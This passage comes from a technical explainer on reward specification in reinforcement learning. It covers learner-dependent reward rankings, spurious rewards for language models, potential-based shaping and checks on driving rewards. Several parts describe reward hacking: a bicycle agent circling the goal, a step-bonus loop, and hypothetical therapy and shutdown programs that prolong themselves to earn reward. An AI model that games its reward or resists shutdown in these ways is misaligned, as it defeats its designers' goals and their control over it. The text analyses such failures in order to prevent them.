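To find out how much the choice of learner matters, Booth and colleagues ran two large comparisons in the episodic version of Hungry Thirsty. The first used Q-learning and 5,196 rewards with entries from the set {±1, ±0.5, ±0.1, ±0.05, 0}. They trained ten agents per reward for 2,000 episodes, at discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 and learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. They scored each reward by the total number of steps without hunger over all of training.

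The second comparison covered four algorithms: Q-learning and three neural-network methods, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Training each agent takes minutes, so Booth and colleagues used only 107 rewards, which participants in their study of human experts had written. Each reward's optimal policy was correct in the easy layouts. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, again with ten agents per reward and algorithm.

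They ranked the rewards by score for each learner and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which measures how often two learners put a pair of rewards in the same order. Ignoring ties, τ is 1 if the learners agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. A value of 0.12 means they agree on about 56% of pairs.

| Rewards | Learners compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
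| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

Knowing which rewards worked with one learner thus barely helped predict which would work with another. The best reward also changed in every comparison except the one between PPO and A2C. For both, the best of the 107 was the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1], which doesn't depend on thirst. For Q-learning with γ = 0.99 it was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is [0, 0, 1, 1] multiplied by 0.55 with 0.05 subtracted, so it doesn't depend on thirst either.

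This differs from Singh and colleagues' result, although Booth and colleagues' set included [−0.05, 0, 1, 0.5], which is similar to the earlier winner. The later agents started afresh every 200 steps, which may have reduced the need for a hint. With ten agents per reward and thousands of candidates, the order of the best rewards could also have been due to chance.

Two of the published numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's description. Nine possible values in four places give 6,561 rewards. Booth and colleagues screen out rewards that favour staying at the water. By direct count, this leaves 3,996 rewards, not the reported 5,196, so the main text must omit some detail of the selection. They also report a p-value of 0.07 for the correlation of 0.04, but by the usual formula a correlation of that size among 5,196 untied ranks would be clearly distinguishable from zero. Neither discrepancy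 changes the main observation that the correlations are very small.

### Separating slow learning from wrong goals

A low score in these experiments can mean that the agent learned too slowly or that it learned the wrong behaviour well. The scores are totals over all of training, so they don't show which happened. If many rewards specify the wrong task, even a perfect set of learners could produce different rankings, because a faster learner would reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

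The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] has this problem. It was among the 107 and produced the largest gap between two algorithms, with 232,055 steps without hunger under DDQN and 107 under A2C. An agent that drinks forever averages 0.17 per step under this reward. By a rough calculation, one that alternates between water and food averages 0.40 when they are 5 steps apart but 0.13 when they are 16 steps apart. The reward therefore seems to specify the right behaviour in the easiest layout of the larger grid and the wrong behaviour in the hardest, so an agent that never eats may have either failed to learn or found the best policy under this reward.

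The size of the gap is also partly an effect of selection, because Booth and colleagues picked the most extreme case. When they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, based on the midpoints of the published intervals. The difference was still statistically significant but only a little over half as large as before.

Varying the discount factor creates a further problem because it can change the optimal policy. With the reward [−0.05, 0, 1, 1] and water and food 16 steps apart, the best policy at γ = 0.99 is to go for the food. At γ = 0.5, all the food eaten after 16 steps adds at most 0.00003 to the discounted return. Moving one step away from the water lowers the expected return by about 0.002, because the agent may become thirsty there and need an extra step to get back, so the best policy is to stay at the water. A change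 in this reward's rank between the two settings could therefore reflect a change in the task.

One case escapes this objection. Booth and colleagues highlight the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], which did badly at γ = 0.99 and well at γ = 0.8. They trained another 1,000 agents at each setting to confirm the difference:

| Discount factor | 90% interval for total steps without hunger | Midpoint as a share of the 400,000 training steps |
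|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4,965 to 20,234 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 86,653 to 101,922 | 24% |

The reward punishes an agent that is fed but thirsty as heavily as one that is starving. But if thirst returns with probability 0.1 on every step, including steps spent eating, the agent cannot control which of the two fed states follows a meal. The expected reward for eating is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.01, and every other step earns −1. Each step of eating is worth 0.99 more than any other step, so at any given discount factor the reward ranks all policies exactly as [0, 0, 1, 1] does, and its failure at γ = 0.99 must come from the learning.

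The scale of the penalties is a plausible explanation. An endless series of −1 rewards has a discounted sum of −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at γ = 0.99 and −5 at γ = 0.8. If Q-learning starts with estimates near zero, the agent overestimates every action until it has tried it many times. Each update lowers an estimate by roughly the learning rate or less, so getting close to −100 takes hundreds of updates for every action in every state. The best reward at γ = 0.99 had a penalty of 0.05, which also gives an endless sum of −5. At γ = 0.5 the best was [−1, −1, 0, 1], whose −1 penalty gives an endless sum of −2. Booth and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits their results, and it would mean that part of the overfitting is to the size of the rewards more than to the behavior they encourage.

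The comparison of learning rates is cleaner than that of discount factors, because the learning rate does not affect the optimal policy. The correlation between learning rates was just 0.11. Random variation must explain some of the disagreement, since rewards with similar true scores will swap ranks by chance when each has only ten agents. The correlation between two separate batches of ten agents with the same learner would help show how much, but the paper's main text does not report it. It is therefore unclear how far 0.11 is from the highest value the experiment could have produced.

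All this evidence also comes from one small gridworld with a known task metric, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that a reward with the right optimal policy can work well with one learner and badly with another. How common this is in other tasks remains unknown.

### Random rewards that improved language models

A more extreme case comes from training language models to solve mathematics problems. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Shao, Li and colleagues replaced this rule with much worse ones in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

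| An answer earns 1 if | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| it matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The coin-toss reward specifies no task, since every policy has an expected reward of 0.5 and is therefore optimal. The wrong labels are a worse specification because they define the task as giving particular incorrect answers. Yet both rewards pass if we judge them by what this learner produces.

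The spurious rewards did not pass this test with most other models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with the wrong labels, but models from the OLMo2 and Llama3 families gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published training methods that use very little supervision. Both worked about as well as correct rewards on Qwen models but often did not improve other models.

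These results show how strongly a reward's effect depends on the learner, but they are not automatically cases of reward overfitting in Booth and colleagues' sense. Overfitting would require an alternative reward that does worse on Qwen but better across models, and the correct reward doesn't fit that description because it does better on Qwen too.

### How noise can act as a training signal

The first version of the paper did not settle what caused the effect. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute it to the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. GRPO then makes the words of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. To prevent large jumps, it clips the update once a word's probability has moved too far from its old value, typically by more than 20%.

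With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average while the probability stays inside this range. Above the range, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, and below it the reverse happens. This pulls the probability back towards its old value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through the effect on words with different old probabilities. A word with an old probability of 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6 and can leave it on either side. For a word at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only pull it upwards. Training on noise therefore strengthens whatever the model already strongly prefers.

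Whether this helps depends on the model's existing habits. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing its reasoning as Python code, which it cannot run. Before training, its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they did not. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

Wu and colleagues suggest instead that the model had already seen the test problems, and that random rewards help it retrieve answers it has memorised. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems.

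To check, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps of calculation. A reward of 1 for an exact answer was too sparse to train on, since the answers often had many decimal places, so they gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 110 earns 0.45. Only the exact answer earns 1, so the denser reward still has the right optimum. Training with it steadily improved performance. Random rewards gave unstable and at best marginal gains, and a reward for being wrong quickly ruined performance.

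Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause. The evidence for memorised problems is strong, but the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in kind, and the model's probabilities on the 10-step problems were typically near 0.5, where clipping has little net effect. The two explanations are compatible, since memorised answers are high-probability outputs, which clipping would strengthen. Results on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, also fit. Its questions postdate the models' training data, and rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy on them by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

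Later work has not fully settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices, and that this is no substitute for an informative reward. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates the switch to memorised answers in particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it partly assumes the contamination it sets out to explain.

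Part of the gain may not need training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better without its official chat format, and that most of the apparent gain from training only brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of improved reasoning should at least require beating a prompt with a few worked examples, which needs no training.

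A test of a training reward therefore depends on the task metric and the learner's starting point. If the designer wants better reasoning, a higher score on memorised problems doesn't measure it, and a poorly prompted starting model makes any reward look effective. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing across several model families and including random or incorrect rewards as controls. If a proposed reward does no better than a random one with the same learner, its content probably did not cause the improvement.

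## When added hints change what a reward asks for

A designer can add a shaping term F to a reward r, so that the agent learns from r + F. This leaves the task specification intact if r + F and r have the same optimal policies, a property called policy invariance. One family of shaping terms has this property in every environment. Terms outside that family, even small ones, can make the worst possible behaviour optimal.

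### A bonus for progress

Suppose an agent starts two steps from a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent walks straight to the goal, its return is 0.9.

Suppose an agent is two steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. To speed up learning, the designer adds a reward of 1 for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal. Walking straight there now gives a return of 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 2.8. But the agent can also step forward and back forever, earning 1 on every second step. That gives 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal.

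A smaller bonus would be safe here, since walking to the goal earns a higher return when the bonus is below about 0.27. That limit falls to about 0.02 when the discount factor is 0.99, and without discounting no positive bonus is safe.

The classic case is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance while riding to a particular place, and rewarded it for moving closer to that goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts that the agent learned to ride in circles at varying distances from the goal, which earned reward indefinitely without completing the task. The distance had to vary because the reward was for getting closer. If there is no penalty for moving away, a lap that goes from 60 metres away to 40 and back earns the agent reward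 for 20 metres of progress.

A shaping term can also make the agent learn faster while lowering the best performance it can reach. An endless loop is easy to notice, but here the designer sees only the faster learning, and Knox and colleagues consider this failure perhaps worse.

### Potential-based shaping

The remedy is to charge the agent for losing ground at the rate that it earns for gaining it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, credits the exact form to Ng, Harada and Russell, who published it in 1999. This is the potential shaping that appeared earlier among the changes that keep the ranking of all policies. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for each state s, usually higher for states closer to success, and the shaping term for a step from s to s′ is

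F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, these terms add up as follows:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …

= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms carry the same discount, so they cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the sum approaches −Φ(s₀).

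The agent does not choose its starting state, so it can't influence this amount. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of all policies by the same constant, so their ranking stays the same. The proof does not depend on the original reward or on how the environment behaves.

In the two-step example, the designer could set the potential to minus the distance from the goal:

| Step | Plain bonus | Potential-based term |
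|---|---|---|
| From distance 2 to distance 1 | 1 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 |
| From distance 1 back to distance 2 | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 |
| From distance 1 to the goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 |

Walking to the goal adds 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 to the return. One lap forward and back adds 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, and repeating the lap forever adds 0.38 / (1 − 0.81) = 2. The reward for the goal itself raises the return for reaching it to 2.9, while the return for going back and forth stays at 2.

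Other additions may also be harmless in a particular environment. But if the guarantee must hold for any original reward and any rules of movement, a term that depends only on the step must take this form. Roughly, this is because if an addition left a net gain around a loop, one could build an environment in which going round that loop was the best thing to do.

### What the guarantee requires

The cancellation can fail at the end of an episode. If the episode stops after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not shrink to 0, so the agent's return still depends on the potential of its last state. The designer can prevent this by giving every terminal state a potential of 0.

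Suppose a robot can take one of two routes to a goal worth 1, with no discounting. The first succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise ends in a pit one step from the goal. The second succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise ends in a pit ten steps away. If the potential of every state is minus its distance to the goal, the final potential averages −0.4 on the first route and −3 on the second. Adding these to the expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.7 gives 0.2 and −2.3, so the shaped reward is higher for the route that fails more often. Setting the potential of both pits to 0 restores the correct order. A state in which a time limit ends the episode also needs a potential of 0.

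The discount factor in F also has to match the one in the agent's return. Suppose an agent starts one step from a doorway, with the goal one step beyond it. The goal is worth 1, the doorway has a potential of 5, and the other states have a potential of 0. The agent maximises its return with γ = 0.99.

| Behaviour | Return with γ = 0.99 in F | Return with γ = 1 in F |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the doorway to the goal | 0.99 | 1.04 |
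| Stop in the doorway forever | 0 | 5 |

With the matching value, the agent receives 4.95 for entering the doorway and then loses 0.05 for each step it stays, which cancels the gain exactly. With γ = 1 in F, it receives 5 for entering and loses nothing by staying. The mismatch adds 0.01 × Φ(s′) to every step, a steady reward for being in a high-potential state.

This mistake is easy to make because, as Knox points out, algorithms often discount more heavily than the problem does. A designer who regards the task as undiscounted may write F without γ and then train with γ = 0.99. F has to use the learner's γ to preserve the optimal policies of the problem the learner is solving.

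Muslimani and colleagues add a condition for comparing distributions over trajectories, such as the earlier mix of successful drives and crashes. They prove that, without a time limit, every potential-based term preserves the order of two such distributions if and only if both have the same distribution of starting states. The result extends beyond policies in the usual sense, because only an agent that remembers its past can produce some trajectory distributions.

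Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, from each trajectory's return. Policies compared over the same mix of starting states keep their ranking, because their expected returns all fall by the same average potential. The order can reverse if the mixes differ, or if two individual trajectories start from different states. For example, if one trajectory returns 5 from a state with potential 0 and another returns 6 from a state with potential 3, their returns after shaping are 5 and 3. A designer who checks a shaped reward by comparing example drives should therefore compare drives that start from the same state.

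### The same hint as an initial estimate

Wiewiora shows that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the learner a different starting guess. Take two Q-learning agents. The first learns with the shaping term. The second learns from the original reward alone, but the designer adds Φ(s) to its initial estimate for every action in state s. If Q denotes the first agent's estimates and Q′ the second's, then at the start

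Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

After a step, Q-learning moves an estimate by the learning rate times an error. The first agent's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxᵇ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

Grouping each potential with the estimate for the same state gives

r + γ maxᵇ [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is r + γ maxᵇ Q′(s′, b) − Q′(s, a), the second agent's error. The same experience therefore changes both agents' estimates by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at Φ(s).

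The agents also choose actions the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates within a state, since Φ(s) is the same for every action there. The usual rules meet this condition, including always picking the action with the highest estimate, or doing so most of the time with occasional random moves. Wiewiora proves the result for Q-learning and states that it extends to related methods that learn from the difference between successive value estimates.

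For these learners, potential-based shaping therefore has the same effect as putting prior knowledge into the initial value function, as Sutton and Barto advise. If the potential is misleading, the learner starts with poor value estimates, which it can correct through experience.

However, the guarantee does not cover how fast an agent learns, and the correction may take a long time. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent must find a goal, the time to find it can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are below the true values. If the estimates start too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially.

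The equivalence also shows exactly how subtracting 1 from every reward affects learning in Hungry Thirsty. Giving every state the same potential b adds γb − b to the reward at each step. This equals −1 when b = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. If we ignore the 200-step limit, learning from [−1, −1, 0, 0] with estimates that start at 0 is the same as learning from [0, 0, 1, 1] with estimates that start at 100. Starting at 100 is very optimistic, because no policy can earn more than that under [0, 0, 1, 1].

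For small worlds, Wiewiora recommends initialising the estimates with the potential instead of using shaping. Shaping may still be useful with continuous states, where an agent's restricted representation may not allow this initialisation.

### When a reward mixes in value

A hint can also enter a reward without anyone adding it as a separate term. People value some things for their own sake and other things because they lead to something else. Marklund and colleagues call these terminal and instrumental goals, and study what happens when a reward function treats an instrumental goal as terminal.

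Here, a policy is judged by its long-run average reward per step, without discounting. The true reward r expresses the terminal goals. The value V\* of a state measures how much reward the agent can expect from that state onwards under the optimal policy, relative to the average. A state can have a low reward and a high value, like the last uncomfortable minutes before a long-awaited event.

A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

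c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

β is the degree of conflation. When it is near 0, the proxy is almost the true reward, and when it is 1, the proxy is the value function. The numbers c and k allow for rescaling the proxy or adding a constant to it, neither of which changes the ranking of policies. Marklund and colleagues assume that r and V\* differ by more than rescaling and a constant, because otherwise the distinction between them would be meaningless.

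The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state, the reward is 0, and "move" takes the agent to an intermediate state with a small probability ε. The intermediate state has a reward of −1. From there, "move" always leads to the goal, which has a large reward M, while "stay" keeps the agent where it is. After the goal, the agent returns to the common state.

In this example, M = 20 and ε = 1/30, and the proxy differs from the true reward only in the intermediate state, where it gives 1 instead of −1. The table shows values relative to the common state.

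| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 17.8 | 1 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.4 | 20 |

An agent that always moves completes a cycle in 32 steps on average, spending 30 in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Per cycle, it earns 20 − 1 = 19 in true reward and 20 + 1 = 21 in proxy reward.

| Policy | Average proxy reward per step | Average true reward per step |
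|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Complete the full cycle | 21/32 ≈ 0.66 | 19/32 ≈ 0.59 |
| Go to the intermediate state and stay | 1 | −1 |

The policy that is optimal under the proxy reward is the worst possible policy under the true reward. Although the proxy reward for the goal is still twenty times that for the intermediate state, the agent can be at the goal for at most one step in 32 but can spend all its time in the intermediate state.

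The degree of conflation in this proxy, calculated directly from the definition, is about 0.106. Failure starts at a degree of about 0.087. With the other two proxy rewards fixed at 0 and 20, staying becomes optimal once the intermediate state's reward exceeds 20/31, or about 0.65.

The outcome also depends on how often the agent can reach the goal. With ε = 1/15, a cycle takes only 17 steps and averages 21/17 ≈ 1.24 proxy reward per step, so the correct policy again scores highest on the proxy. Distance had a similar effect in Hungry Thirsty, where one reward kept the agent at the water only when the food was far away.

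Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state environment, however small the minimum degree of conflation, every policy that is optimal for the proxy has a true average reward of −1 when M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a minimum degree of 0.1, their proof assumes M above 900 and ε below 1/30. The failure at M = 20 shows that these conditions are far from necessary.

The theorem answers a hopeful view of imperfect rewards, according to which credit for useful intermediate states merely encourages an agent to do the task as a person would. That can happen, but it depends on the environment. Marklund and colleagues identify two warning signs:

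- The agent cannot often visit the states with high reward.
- The agent can often visit some state with high value, although the reward there is well below average.

One hypothetical example is a therapy program for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment asks the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. If the program earns reward for each short success, it could do best by prompting short successes forever, because a cure would end the therapy and any further reward. In another hypothetical example, the designer wants the program to shut itself down, and the proxy reward includes some reward for each step towards doing so. The program can then earn more reward by staying on and continuing to take steps.

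These cases are illustrations, not experiments, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only their small environment. They also expect few real reward functions to be an exact mixture of reward and value, though they prove that a common method of learning rewards from human choices can produce one.

The failure also depends on using little or no discounting. With γ = 0.99, an agent in the intermediate state can expect a proxy return of about 100 from staying and 84 from cycling, so the proxy still fails. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about 10 and 23, and the correct policy is optimal. A designer who tested this proxy only with a short horizon would miss the failure.

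### Rewarding a position and rewarding an improvement

Marklund and colleagues' theorem is consistent with the guarantee for potential-based shaping. Both involve extra reward for states that lead to success, but the proxy gives it on every step the agent spends in the valuable state, while potential-based shaping gives it once when the agent enters the state and subtracts it when the agent leaves.

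Suppose the designer of the three-state environment uses the value function as the potential. There is no discounting, so F is the change in value. Moving from the common state to the intermediate one adds 17.8, moving on to the goal adds 1.6, and returning to the common state subtracts 19.4. A full cycle adds nothing overall, and neither does staying in the intermediate state, so the averages are still 0.59 for the cycle and −1 for staying.

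The shaped reward is also much easier to learn from. At the intermediate state, "move" now gives −1 + 1.59 = 0.59, while "stay" gives −1. At the goal, the agent receives 20 − 19.41 = 0.59. In the common state, "move" has a 1 in 30 chance of adding 17.8, which averages 0.59. Every step of the best policy has the same expected reward, so the agent can detect a mistake immediately instead of waiting for the next visit to the goal.

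The value function is usually unknown before training, so *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) proposes using the agent's current estimate of it as the potential. Because this potential changes as the agent learns, the proof for a fixed potential does not apply directly. The paper gives separate convergence proofs for agents that store their values in a table.

The same choice arises in robotics, where *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares two ways of shaping rewards for a walking humanoid robot. At each step, "direct" shaping gives the robot the current level of Φ, while potential-based shaping gives it the improvement in Φ. A designer could base both on the same idea of good posture or speed.

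Hungry Thirsty shows how large the difference can be. Under [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], an agent that keeps drinking throughout a 200-step episode collects about 0.445 × 200 = 89. Suppose instead that the designer starts with the task metric [0, 0, 1, 1] and gives states without thirst a potential of 0.5. Without discounting, the agent gains 0.5 when a drink removes its thirst and loses 0.5 when thirst returns. These amounts add up to at most 0.5 over the episode, and if the final step cancels any remaining potential, the agent can't influence their total. The agent still gets a signal that water is useful, but it can no longer earn a large return by drinking alone.

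### Telling a hint from part of the goal

All of this assumes the designer knows which parts of the reward are hints. Published rewards often combine many terms without labelling the hints, and Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they surveyed included shaping. To tell shaping terms from true components of the goal, they suggest asking what happens when an agent optimises the reward well.

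Their example of a true component is the cost of gas. Like a hint, it can conflict with other goals, because it discourages hard acceleration even when accelerating would avoid a collision. But when the designer weights true components correctly, trading one off against another can raise overall utility. Suppose that accelerating costs 0.05 in gas and lowers the chance of a collision by a tenth of a percentage point. If a collision costs 200, the lower risk is worth 0.2, so a good optimiser accelerates. When the gas is worth more than the reduction in risk, saving it is the right decision.

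A penalty for changing lanes, which one of the surveyed rewards contained, can instead make the optimal policy worse overall. Changing lanes is often unnecessary, so the penalty may help an agent learn to drive steadily, but it also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. If the penalty is 0.5 and the move would again reduce the expected collision penalty by 0.2, the optimal policy stays in its lane. In Knox and colleagues' terms, effective optimisation can increase a shaping attribute at the expense of overall utility, whereas it increases a true attribute only at the expense of other attributes.

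A true component with the wrong weight can do the same damage as a hint. If the designer overstates the cost of gas tenfold, the agent won't spend 0.05 on gas to avoid an expected loss of 0.2. But gas has a correct weight, which is its actual cost. If nobody minds lane changes in themselves, the correct weight for the lane-change penalty in the specification is zero.

A passenger who gets carsick, however, may have reason to prefer fewer lane changes, and a small penalty for them would measure part of what that passenger wants. One therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether a term is a hint. Knox and colleagues accept that the boundary is not always clear in driving, where there is no agreed true objective.

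## Eight sanity checks for a reward as a specification

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions, the first of which is to look for unsafe shaping. The checks help when nobody can calculate an optimal policy, as in driving. Most need only the written reward, a few imagined trajectories and some arithmetic.

Five of the checks detect flaws: unsafe shaping, an ordering of trajectories that contradicts human consensus, an unacceptable tolerance for risk, loopholes that an agent can learn, and missing attributes. An attribute is one component of the reward, such as progress, fuel or collisions. The other three give warnings about redundant attributes, trial-and-error design and incomplete descriptions of the problem. In their 2022 preprint, Knox and colleagues counted missing attributes as a warning instead of a flaw.

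A reward can pass all eight checks and still specify the wrong task, because they cover only common mistakes.

### The 19 driving papers

Knox and colleagues tried the checks on published rewards for autonomous driving. When their survey began, they found 13 papers on reinforcement learning for driving in leading robotics and machine learning venues. They included all 13 and added six from respected venues that specialise in driving.

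Knox and colleagues chose ten of these 19 papers, arbitrarily by their own account, and asked the researchers for details missing from the papers. A collision appears to be impossible in one of the ten tasks, so the calculations of return described below cover only the other nine. The findings on ordering and risk therefore rest on nine rewards published between 2017 and 2020. Knox and colleagues looked less closely at the nine papers they had not chosen, and suspect that a similar share of them have the ordering problem.

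### Unsafe shaping

To run this check, a designer asks whether each term of the reward measures a desired outcome or encourages a way of achieving it. Any term that encourages a method needs a justification, either a technique with a proven guarantee, such as potential-based shaping, or a persuasive argument that the term is harmless in this task. If a term has neither, the reward fails the check, and the designer can delete the term, replace it with a safe form, or define the true reward separately and report both returns.

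Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, four clearly did not, and two were debatable. Four papers penalised distance from the centre of the lane. Others penalised changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or having the turn signal on, and some rewarded overtaking or keeping a distance from other vehicles.

Like the lane-change penalty discussed earlier, a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane can make driving worse, because it makes the car less likely to give a wobbling cyclist more room.

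Whether a reward term counts as shaping is sometimes debatable, because it depends on what the task is. One reward encouraged keeping to the right when the lane was free, which is a legal duty in some US states and a habit elsewhere. Another penalised distance from the lane centre, but a higher-level program told the agent which lane to use, so staying in that lane was arguably its whole task. Knox and colleagues lean towards calling this penalty shaping, because the instruction did not require perfect centring.

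### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The ordering check compares two trajectories when people agree on which is better. The designer calculates the return of each, and the reward fails if the trajectory people consider worse gets the higher return. The designer then changes the reward until the order matches people's ranking. A single failure proves the reward is flawed, and the flaw is serious if people strongly prefer one of the trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues developed a graded version of this comparison, which the next section describes.

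For driving, Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that everyone affected would prefer the parked car. The returns in the earlier example (10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash) pass this check. In a talk, Knox gives a simple reward that fails it. The car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for a crash, so four steps of progress followed by a crash give 4 − 1 = 3, more than the parked car's 0.

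The calculations follow the earlier advice not to discount rewards in episodic tasks, although nearly all the papers discounted them to help their algorithms learn. Discounting would make a late crash count for very little.

Seven of the nine rewards in the table gave a higher return to the crash. CARLA is a driving simulator that many of the papers used.

| Task | Main rewards and penalties | Crash halfway | Stay parked |
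|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −0.1 per step and per acceleration; crash penalty that grows with speed | −2,342 | −120 |
| Crossing an intersection | −0.01 per step; 1 for arriving; −10 for a crash | −10.1 | −1 |
| Roundabout | speed; −0.1 per step; −10 for a crash | 601.5 | −50 |
| Town, original CARLA reward | 1 per metre; small penalties for damage and leaving the lane | 501 | 0 |
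| Town, with turn commands | speed; −100 for hitting a vehicle; −100 per step in the opposite lane | 16,900 | 0 |
| Town, with a motion planner | 100 for arriving; −50 for a crash; terms for target speed and distance from obstacles | 174.8 | −3,711.2 |
| Town, along a computed path | up to 1 per step for matching a target speed; −1 when the episode ends | 599 | 25 |
| Highway | speed; 0.5 per overtake; −10 for a crash | about 670 | 0 |
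| Racing game | speed | 532,980 | 0 |

The crash return for the crowd task comes from applying the reward's stated formula. Knox and colleagues report −515.71, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed, but their later results for this reward match the value that includes it.

The seven failing reward functions reward the car throughout the drive, and the total outweighs the penalty for one crash. In the town task with turn commands, a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 60 points ten times a second, or 36 points per metre. Knox and colleagues assume that a crash brings a penalty of 100 points for hitting a vehicle and 1,000 for spending a second in the opposite lane. The car earns back those 1,100 points in about 31 metres. In the original CARLA reward, as they describe it, completely wrecking the car reduces the reward by 0.00002, the same as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre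 of progress.

The result rarely depends on how far the car gets before it crashes. In the roundabout task, even a car that crashes immediately scores −11, while a parked car loses 50 in time penalties.

One of the seven is less certain. In the motion planner task, the parked car scores badly because Knox and colleagues assume it keeps aiming for 60 km/h and is penalized at every step for missing that speed. But the agent sets its own target speed and can lower it repeatedly. If it brings the target close to zero, the same calculation gives the parked car about 2,290, because it is still rewarded for being far from obstacles. That is better than crashing but also better than the 549.6 for a successful drive, so the reward would still put two trajectories in the wrong order.

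Knox and colleagues also say that real-world safety standards should not apply to the racing game, where a crash hurts nobody. If that game is excluded, the crash scores higher than the alternative under six of the eight remaining rewards.

The two rewards that passed, for the crowd and the intersection, are also the only two of the ten without shaping. The sample is too small to establish a link, but one is plausible because neither gives the car any positive reward before it arrives, so a car that crashes halfway has accumulated nothing to offset the penalty.

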